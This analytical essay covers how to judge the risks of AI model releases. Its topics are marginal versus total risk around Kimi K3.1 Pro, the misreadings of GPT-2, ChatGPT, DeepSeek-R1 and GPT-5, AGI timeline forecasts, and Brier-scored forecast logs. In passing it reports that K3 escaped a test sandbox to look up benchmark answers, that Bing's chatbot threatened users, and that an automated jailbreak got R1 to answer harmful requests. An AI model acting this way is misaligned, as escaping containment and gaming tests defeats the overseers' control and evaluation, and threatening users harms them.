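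Giving defenders access first, as with Claude Mythos Preview, improves these figures for a while. The bank raises *d* to 70% while attackers are still at 10%, so its usable flaws fall to 3. The number returns to 6 when attackers get a comparable model. The utility benefits only if the delay gives it time to install repairs.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against three baselines

Moonshot launched an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the environments where the model practised tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. The weights became public on 4 November.

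Moonshot measured the effect with a test in which models exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and each of the other three scores could serve as a baseline.

| Baseline | Its score | Difference made by K3.1 Pro | Verdict on help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
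| The same model trained without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points | Lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points | Much higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points | About the same |

The right baseline depends on who is deciding what. For Moonshot, which had to decide whether to filter the data, it is the unfiltered model. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A government deciding whether to object to the release should compare it with the world without the release, which already contains DeepSeek's model. A utility that last reviewed its defences in July should compare the release with K3, and on that comparison the utility needs a new review.

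Most headlines used the first baseline, which made Moonshot look best. A reader could easily have concluded that freely available models had become less dangerous, even though the best of them had become far better at hacking since the summer.

The 4.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's model could easily be chance on a test with 100 tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and the 81% doesn't measure how hard that would be. The filtering also concerned only hacking. K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers, and a lower hacking score is weak evidence about whether its successor would overstep its limits in the same way.

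The 90.5% figure is the one to use as evidence, because it shows what a developer of open-weight models can now build. Moonshot's restraint reduced the direct effect of this release, but it did not change the likelihood that another developer with the same ability and less concern about misuse will publish a model that strong.

Government policy may have influenced Moonshot's choice. InternetUA notes that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware and on tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Because the proposal came first, it cannot be an effect of K3.1 Pro, though someone who saw both stories in the same week might have thought it was.

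### The dispute over marginal risk

Compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, K3.1 Pro adds almost nothing to the cyberattack pathway. Defenders of marginal-risk analysis argue that release decisions should depend only on this comparison, because if Moonshot had kept its weights private, attackers would have downloaded V4.1-Flash instead. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much open models add to the help people could already get from closed models or a search engine, and found the research on cyberattacks and bioweapons insufficient to answer the question. The approach keeps people from blaming a release for dangers that already existed and from imposing restrictions that burden users without protecting anyone.

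Critics answer that the baseline keeps rising. Suppose a pathway has a probability of 1% and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of its current value. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds about 0.24. A rule that blocks only releases that add more than 0.25 points would allow all ten, and the probability would reach 2.6% without anyone having decided to accept that level of risk.

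The problem is sharper in the hacking scores. If K3 was the best open model on Moonshot's test in July, the best open score had risen 52 points by late October, from 33.3% to 85.7%. K3.1 Pro added nothing to that rise beyond what V4.1-Flash achieved, while V4.1-Flash added 4.7 points beyond what K3.1 Pro achieved. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the two contributions add up to only 4.7 of the 52 points.

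Moonshot's stated aim has the same weakness. Filtering kept the model from setting a new record for open models on this test, but the limit rises as soon as a rival publishes a stronger model, and Moonshot can then publish a stronger one too. The clause in Anthropic's old policy that tied its safeguards to those of competitors rested on similar reasoning.

By contrast, in conventional risk management as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk until it meets them. A fixed limit on the hacking ability of open models would have applied equally to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whichever came first. But once one developer has exceeded the limit, it forbids later releases that make no difference to the risk, and no single company can make the others comply.

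Whether to look at marginal or total risk depends largely on who is deciding. A developer that cannot influence its rivals has good reason to look at marginal risk, as long as it includes the chance that its release will encourage others to follow. A government writing a rule for all developers is deciding on the whole series of releases, so it should look at total risk. Critics are right that marginal risk is a poor basis for such a rule.

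For every release, an analyst can report the change since the previous day and the change since a date that stays fixed all year. On Moonshot's test, the entry for K3.1 Pro would show no change in the best open score since the previous day and a rise of 52 points since July.

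## Releases that were misread at the time

Most headlines about Kimi K3.1 Pro used the baseline that made its developer look better. Readers of earlier releases made similar mistakes, and enough time has passed to see what they got wrong.

A reading counts as a misreading only if someone made it within about 30 days of the release, it named or clearly implied a risk pathway or a pace of AI progress, and later evidence contradicted it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary", but his comment came too late to count, almost eight weeks after the launch. Complaints about a model's tone don't count either, because they imply nothing about risk. A forecast that gives an event a 15% probability is hard to contradict even if the event happens, because such events should happen about one time in seven if the forecaster is right.

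GPT-2, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 all meet the test at least in part, but they can't show how often people misread releases. They are well known partly because people misread them, and nobody counted the readings that turned out right. Four misreadings would be an error rate of 10% if there were 40 readings, but 1% if there were 400. The cases are useful for finding out which step of the mapping failed.

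### GPT-2: an alarm about fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full one because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam.

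When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, Wired's headline that day called it too dangerous to make public, and the Guardian's was similar. The pathway they implied was a flood of machine-written disinformation. Three days later the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton mocked the alarm in a post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines. It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

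The evidence at GPT-2's launch was mostly about how well it could write. OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, took ten tries, and on familiar topics the model produced reasonable text about half the time. The launch material did not show that propagandists lacked text, or that machine-written text would reach more people than human-written text.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published its own full version on 5 November 2019, along with what it and its partners had learned:

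- In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The half-sized version, which had been public since August, scored 6.72.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies.
- OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone.
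- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The last finding is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had withheld the full model for most of the period, although people had been able to use an almost equally convincing version for over two months. The feared flood did not follow the full release either. In May 2024, when far better models were available, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations using its systems. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them.

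Defenders of the staged release argue that OpenAI wanted to set a norm. They say that if developers will one day have to withhold a dangerous model, they should practise on one that is probably harmless, when mistakes matter less. OpenAI had said at launch that the field would eventually need to address publication norms. Critics answered that a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next one, and that secrecy makes defence harder. Zellers and colleagues supported the second point in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They built a fake news generator, Grover, and found that it could detect its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternatives.

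The defence seems right about the decision, but it does not justify the headlines, which presented a precaution as a forecast. A developer can reasonably withhold a model that it thinks is only 5% likely to be dangerous, just as later companies added safeguards because they could not rule a capability out. The norm partly survived, since in 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group first, with much stronger evidence of danger.

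Readers went wrong in moving from GPT-2's capability to its deployment. They saw that the model could write a convincing article but did not ask who would want the article, what it would save them or who would read it. The pace of progress was a better reason to worry. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones did better on almost every test, although it had not trained any of them for those tasks. Scott Alexander, a blogger, recognised this as evidence of the pace of progress within five days, in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. GPT-3, over a hundred times larger, followed in 2020.

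### ChatGPT: a modest research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay in the AI newsletter Obsolete, points out that ChatGPT built on InstructGPT, a model from almost a year earlier, which built on GPT-3 from 2020. The main changes were that the model could hold a conversation and that anyone could use it.

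OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 10 December that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. His colleagues later told MIT Technology Review that they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, and that its popularity had surprised them. They described the model's abilities accurately, and misread the release only in the sense that presenting it as a modest preview implied modest consequences. ChatGPT therefore fits the test less well than the other three cases.

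Evidence of larger consequences appeared within the 30 days. ChatGPT had a million users after five days. On 13 December CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had to be more cautious with chatbots than a start-up, because its reputation was at stake. On 21 December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to respond to ChatGPT. An analyst watching the race pathway could therefore have seen a cautious rival begin to hurry three weeks after the launch.

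The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft announced one for its search engine Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bing's chatbot then insulted and threatened some of its first users, and within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns. This is fairly direct evidence that the hurry had made testing worse.

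ChatGPT was also a poor guide to what the most advanced models could do. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, but didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023. Anyone who took ChatGPT's mistakes as the limit of AI was judging a model OpenAI had already surpassed. Obsolete argues that the gap between training and release later narrowed, as competitors began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

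It is harder to say how much of the race ChatGPT caused. Google already had a capable chatbot, and Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. Someone would probably have released a similar product within a year or two. ChatGPT therefore mainly brought the race forward, to a time when developers had no safety frameworks and governments had hardly begun to consider rules.

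People misread the causal half of the mapping. For anyone who had followed the earlier models, ChatGPT had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of what AI could do. But the likelihood ratio doesn't measure the effects of a hundred million people starting to use a product and the largest technology companies deciding that they need one too.

### DeepSeek-R1: a shock about cost and parity

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights under a licence that let anyone use and change them, along with a free app that displayed the model's reasoning.

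A week later the app was at the top of Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost 17% of its value in one day. The loss of almost $600 billion was the largest any company had taken in a day on the US stock market. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Many people concluded that China had caught up, that a leading model now cost about $6 million, and that export controls on chips had failed. Two of the claims in circulation were overstated and two were largely right.

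| Claim in January 2025 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model costs $6 million | The figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1 | Overstated |
| China has caught up | R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3 | Overstated |
| Strong reasoning models are now open to everyone | Anyone could download, run and alter R1 | Right |
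| American developers face more competition | Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward | Right |

DeepSeek had published the cost calculation itself, in its December 2024 technical report on V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It explained in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Comparing it with an American company's total spending was misleading because it covered only the chip time used to train one model.

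The cost figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so the crash could hardly have been a response to it as news. In *GPT-5*, a later essay comparing the reactions to R1 and GPT-5, Mowshowitz argues that investors had suddenly noticed facts that were already known and misunderstood several others. His other reasons for the overreaction include the viral app, an unfamiliar writing style that made the model seem better than it was, and a story about Chinese momentum.

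R1 matched o1, a model already on sale, but was behind the frontier when it came out. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and o1 solved 48.9%. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) even counts R1 as an open model that surpassed o1. But OpenAI had reported a score of 71.7% for o3 a month before R1's release.

A more accurate reading was available on 29 January. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost roughly fitted the usual rate at which costs fall. Amodei was a competitor who wanted stricter export controls, so readers had good reason to discount his account, but they could check its main points against DeepSeek's own report.

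Later events supported this account and showed that American chips still mattered despite cheap training. Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July 2025, more than before the crash. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips when this failed.

The part about competition held up well. Altman's promise to bring releases forward is much stronger evidence of a race than two launches on the same day, because he said why OpenAI was changing its schedule. He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which it had once withheld.

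R1 also mattered for misuse, which attracted less attention than its price. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had refused none of the 50 harmful requests they tried using an automated jailbreak method. Because the weights were public, DeepSeek could not fix this for people who had already downloaded them. An analyst who looked at what R1 changed for attackers, rather than at the stock market, would have found that it gave them a modest but lasting increase in help.

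In this case people used the wrong baselines, comparing the cost of one training run with whole budgets and a new Chinese model with an older American one. They then judged the model's importance by the size of the market's reaction.

### GPT-5: disappointment taken for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the launch went badly. OpenAI removed its older models without warning, and the system that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer had technical faults. Within days, over 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back an earlier model, GPT-4o.

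New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown in AI progress, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Unlike those who commented on ChatGPT, these commentators made a clear claim about the pace of progress, and some drew conclusions about catastrophic risk from it.

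Newport gave one of the best-argued versions of the claim in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, written two weeks after the launch. He attributed the disappointment to a change in how companies trained their models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved because developers made pretraining larger. When this began to bring smaller gains, developers turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and he expected post-training to bring better products but no more large leaps.

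About a week after GPT-5 launched, Karpf argued in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth, though the curve later flattens. He also insisted that GPT-5 be judged by what AI's promoters had promised, rather than by whether it beat GPT-4. He wrote that the promoters had spent two years predicting a radical change, but GPT-5 still made up facts and could not count the letters in "blueberry".

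Karpf's standard is a fair way to judge the promoters. Anyone who had believed their promises should have trusted them less after GPT-5. But a broken promise does not show that progress has slowed, because the promoters may have promised too much from the start. The blueberry mistake is also weak evidence about the pace of progress, since models had made such errors throughout several years of rapid improvement.

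The S-curve argument could be tested against the data. If progress were flattening, each doubling of the time horizon should have taken longer than the one before. Epoch AI found a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was smaller than the 36-fold increase before it but took 29 months instead of 34. On this measure, progress had not slowed, because the earlier increase was about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months, and the later one was about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months.

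### How the choice of predecessor misled readers

Obsolete argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. Time horizons show this effect. The figures from that time for o3 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

| Compared with | Its time horizon | Released before GPT-5 | GPT-5's gain | Implied doubling time |
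|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 5 min | 29 months | 25-fold | 6.2 months |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 16 weeks | 1.5-fold | 6.5 months |
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | 4 weeks | 1.25-fold | 3 months |

The smallest gain, over Grok 4, implies the fastest progress because GPT-5 came out so soon after it. None of the comparisons over short periods is reliable, since METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 spanned a factor of four. A sceptic could also have cited the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. That implies a doubling time of nearly a year. The measurements were consistent with a slowdown since April, but they did not support one since GPT-4.

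Familiar benchmarks added to the confusion. When Obsolete asked the writer of the New Scientist article which tests had shown smaller gains, the writer's examples included HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. GPT-3 solved none of them, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points because only 33 points were left. But the failure rate fell by a factor of three from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of five from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, which was still a hard test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

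GPT-5 was also not the best model OpenAI could build. Altman said the company could have made another giant model but was short of chips, so it had tried to make a very useful one that was cheap to run. Three weeks before the launch, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Mowshowitz adds that many users judged GPT-5 by its fast version, although only the reasoning version was at the frontier.

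The Financial Times made matters worse by cutting short a quotation from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. It printed his remark that people would naturally focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI, but left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The paper restored the sentence after Brundage complained, but most readers had probably seen the first version.

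The misreading spread to policy circles in Washington, although its effect there is uncertain. Obsolete notes that shortly after Sacks's comments, the US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had already announced in July that the government would allow the sales, so GPT-5 cannot have caused the original decision. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the administration had already chosen its general approach and that GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for it.

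### What followed GPT-5

Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, were also small improvements on their predecessors. But with them, coding agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use. A small rise in capability can have a large practical effect when a task consists of many steps. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step task right 97% of the time completes the whole task in 22% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in 61% of attempts.

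METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon at least seven times as long as GPT-5's. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd adds that in that month AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

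These results contradict the claim that progress had stalled, but they are weaker evidence against Newport's complaint that benchmark gains overstate usefulness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was growing. The data come from two companies, and real work is hard to divide into tasks, but the comparison suggests that the critics of 2025 had found a real weakness in the benchmarks and drawn the wrong conclusion from it about the pace of progress.

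Newport was also partly right about training, since the returns from pretraining had probably shrunk. But he wrongly assumed that post-training could not produce large gains, when developers had been scaling it up for less than a year.

### A careful forecast that events overtook

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had thought harder about the question than most commentators. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published 13 days after GPT-5's launch, he judged that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. He gave numerical forecasts for the full automation of AI research and development, the central step in the runaway acceleration pathway.

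| Full automation by | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The first row implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, since the odds fell from 1:3 to 3:17. The reasoning began with a failed expectation. In early 2025 Greenblatt had seen a good case for very fast progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful results. If that had gone as well as possible, time horizons could have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes.

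Greenblatt then looked at the time horizon, which had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. But the acceleration in 2025 might have been a single jump when o3 came out, with ordinary progress since. He settled on a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. At that pace, models would complete two-week tasks half the time by about the start of 2028, and month-long tasks 80% of the time by about the middle or end of 2029.

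The month-long tasks were the most important milestone. Greenblatt gave them a 25% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, which would have required task length to double every 96 days. Two steps would then remain. He expected the first, automating all research engineering (programming and running experiments), to take more than a year. The second, automating the rest of research, including choosing what to study, might take another three to eighteen months. Someone who expected all three steps to go at a normal speed would not have forecast full automation by 2029.

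Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than average and that this made an early plateau less likely. He did not treat GPT-5 as a sign that AI had hit a wall. He lowered his estimate of the chance of a very early arrival but barely changed his estimate for a later one. Most of the press coverage leaves out this distinction.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could serve. Altman's comments about chips lend this objection some support. But the update also drew on the rest of the year's releases, and no developer had produced the eight-hour result.

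In November 2025, Greenblatt still expected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to prove clearly wrong (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). He expected that by early 2027 models could complete a full day's work for a research engineer more often than not.

The estimate rose in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) gives a probability of a little under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, almost the same deadline as the 15% from August. In a footnote, Greenblatt refines this to about 26%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2 since the GPT-5 update. Multiplying that by the earlier 0.53 gives about 1, so the two updates nearly cancelled out and the estimate returned to about where it had been at the start of 2025.

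Greenblatt gave several reasons. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's coding model Codex 5.2 and, soon afterwards, Opus 4.6 had all been better than he expected. He also expected developers to increase training compute considerably during 2026. Most importantly, he had seen agents complete software projects that would have taken people months or years. In his own tests on two very large projects, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work with an hour or two of written guidance.

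Greenblatt also recognized that he had underestimated how well models would do on long tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He had expected them to manage tasks of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but the factor turned out to be around 20. On this kind of work, an agent can write its own tests, run them, and keep correcting its mistakes for as long as the budget lasts, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. Most AI research is harder to check. On a research task, Greenblatt's agents made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

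The trend alone cannot explain the size of the revision. In the comments on Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 timelines update*, a reader calculated that the latest doubling time brought the month-long milestone forward by only about six months, while Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected AI to speed up research more, and expected faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons to start sooner. He said his numbers tended to shift when he thought about them more, and after another week he had lengthened some of them again.

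Greenblatt later wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, in a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* By November, several well-known forecasters had shifted their timelines further than he had in the spring. Among them were Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

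The August forecast underestimated the pace of progress. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. At one doubling every 170 days, time horizons would have reached about 6 hours eight months later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even at the faster pace of 2025, one doubling every 135 days, they would have reached only about 8 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, and the bottom of the estimate's interval was 8.5 hours. METR changed its task set in between, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was clearly too slow.

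The 15% estimate may still have been reasonable. The deadline has not passed, and a low probability can be reasonable even if the event then happens. Greenblatt had expected that fast progress might well produce an eight-hour model by August, and no such model appeared, so lowering the estimate was correct. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 0.53 should occur fairly often even when the hypothesis is true, and someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly will then move away from the truth for a while.

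Greenblatt could have been less confident about the pace. He chose a doubling time between the recent trend and the older one, and Todd reports making the same compromise in his own forecasts. A range of doubling times from, say, 80 to 210 days would have covered what happened, but it would have made the conclusion less striking. Because Greenblatt published the doubling time, the milestone and the gaps after it, readers could later see which of them were wrong. They couldn't check the claim that AI was "hitting a wall" in this way because it didn't include any numbers.

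### Five kinds of error

The other misreadings were more avoidable. The facts that could have corrected them were public at launch or within days for GPT-2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, and within three weeks for ChatGPT. Most of the cases involve several errors, and the same error can make a release look either more or less dangerous than it is.

| Error | Where it occurred | A check within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
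| Capability mistaken for deployment | GPT-2 could write convincing text, and readers inferred a flood of disinformation. ChatGPT is the reverse case, because its familiar technology hid the effect of mass use | Estimate separately who will get the model, who will want to use it and what it saves them |
| A product launch mistaken for the frontier | OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, had announced o3 before R1 matched o1, and had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run | Find out what developers have announced or trained but not released |
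| Comparison with the wrong predecessor | Critics compared GPT-5 with models a few months old and expected a gain the size of GPT-4's. With R1, they compared one training run with whole budgets | Divide the gain by the time it took, and compare costs that cover the same things |
| The right direction on the wrong pathway | GPT-2 was important as evidence of the pace of progress. R1 was important for open weights and competition more than for its price | Go through every pathway before settling on the one in the headlines |
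| Hype or disappointment taken as evidence | Nvidia's shares fell a month after DeepSeek had published its costs. A badly managed launch made GPT-5 look like a technical failure | Look for the new fact behind the reaction, and leave the estimate alone if there is none |

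## Logging the readings and scoring them later

Few people who comment on a release set out their forecasts step by step, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did after GPT-5. Commentators' opinions can also swing while the technology advances steadily. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said they would take another decade to fix. Two months later, as 80,000 Hours recounts, he called them a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in between, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about the same rate throughout. An analyst who keeps a log can check whether such changes of mind make forecasts better or worse.

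### What an entry contains

A log entry is a dated record of a reading, written before the evidence to test it arrives. It lists the node, the node's probability before and after the release, and at least one short-term prediction that would support the reading if it came true. The entry below continues the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra, with illustrative probabilities.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
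| Date | 4 September 2026, one day after the launch |
| Node | A criminal group without state backing breaks into the control network of a large utility by the end of 2027 |
| Probability | 10% before the release, 14% after it |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own tests |
| Short-run prediction | The first outside comparison published by 4 March 2027, with safeguards off, finds that Astra completes more realistic break-ins than GPT-5.6 Sol (70%) |
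| Who settles it | A colleague who did not write the entry |
| If nobody publishes a comparison | The prediction does not count |

The node will probably not come true by the end of 2027, whether or not the reading was right, so the analyst has to test the reading mainly through the short-run prediction. This works only if the prediction's probability depends on the reading. Here the analyst thinks the comparison has an 85% chance of favouring Astra if OpenAI's tests reflect its real ability, and a 25% chance if they overstate it. The analyst is 75% confident in the tests, so the prediction's overall probability is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%.

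Analysts should never edit an old entry. A change of mind goes into a new entry with its own date and reason.

### The Brier score and calibration

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual measure of accuracy in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, its common form is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

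Because the error is squared, analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an analyst believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. If someone makes 20 independent predictions at 30%, about six should come true, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms were generally well calibrated, although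 forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

A log without probabilities is much harder to judge. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own annual predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for safe ones, and readers can't tell which these were without a probability for each.

### Five readings scored

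The releases in this log are invented. The analyst records a probability for each short-run prediction just before the release and another a few days after it, and scores both.

| Release | Prediction | Before | After | Came true? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking model for defenders only | Outside testers report within 90 days that it can break into a copy of a grid operator's network | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 |
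| Large open-weight model | Someone publishes a copy without safeguards within 30 days | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Model with new biological safeguards | Someone reports a universal jailbreak within 60 days | 50% | 30% | No | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Model that disappoints its users | No model sets a record on the Epoch index within 90 days | 30% | 60% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Cheap agent model | Its developer discloses an unauthorised break-in by its agents within 90 days | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |

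For the first release, the score after the reading is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The averages are:

- Before: (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.156
- After: (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.128

The readings improved the forecasts slightly overall, but two of the five updates made them worse. The most harmful update was the one on the disappointing model, where the analyst mistook complaints about the model for evidence that progress was slowing, as many people did with GPT-5.

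Five entries are far too few to show skill. If no record had fallen during those 90 days, the averages would have been 0.236 before and 0.088 after, and the analyst would have seemed very skilled. With scores this scattered, it would take roughly 220 independent entries to distinguish an average gain of 0.028 clearly from chance. An analyst who logged three predictions for every release by the largest American developers would need more than two years to reach that number, and longer if predictions about the same release tend to succeed or fail together.

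### Why the catastrophe almost never scores the forecast

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance this year and someone who gives it 1% will both probably see a year without one. Their Brier scores will then be 0.0025 and 0.0001, a negligible difference. A quiet year is 0.96 times as likely under the higher estimate as under the lower (95/99), so if both people repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 56 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. If the catastrophe did happen, we would learn who had been right too late for it to be of much use.

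Analysts score the early nodes of the pathway and the short-run predictions attached to each reading. The scores test whether analysts understand what models can do, who has access to them and how well the safeguards hold. The later nodes remain largely untested, and analysts who score well on the early nodes may still be wrong about the later ones.

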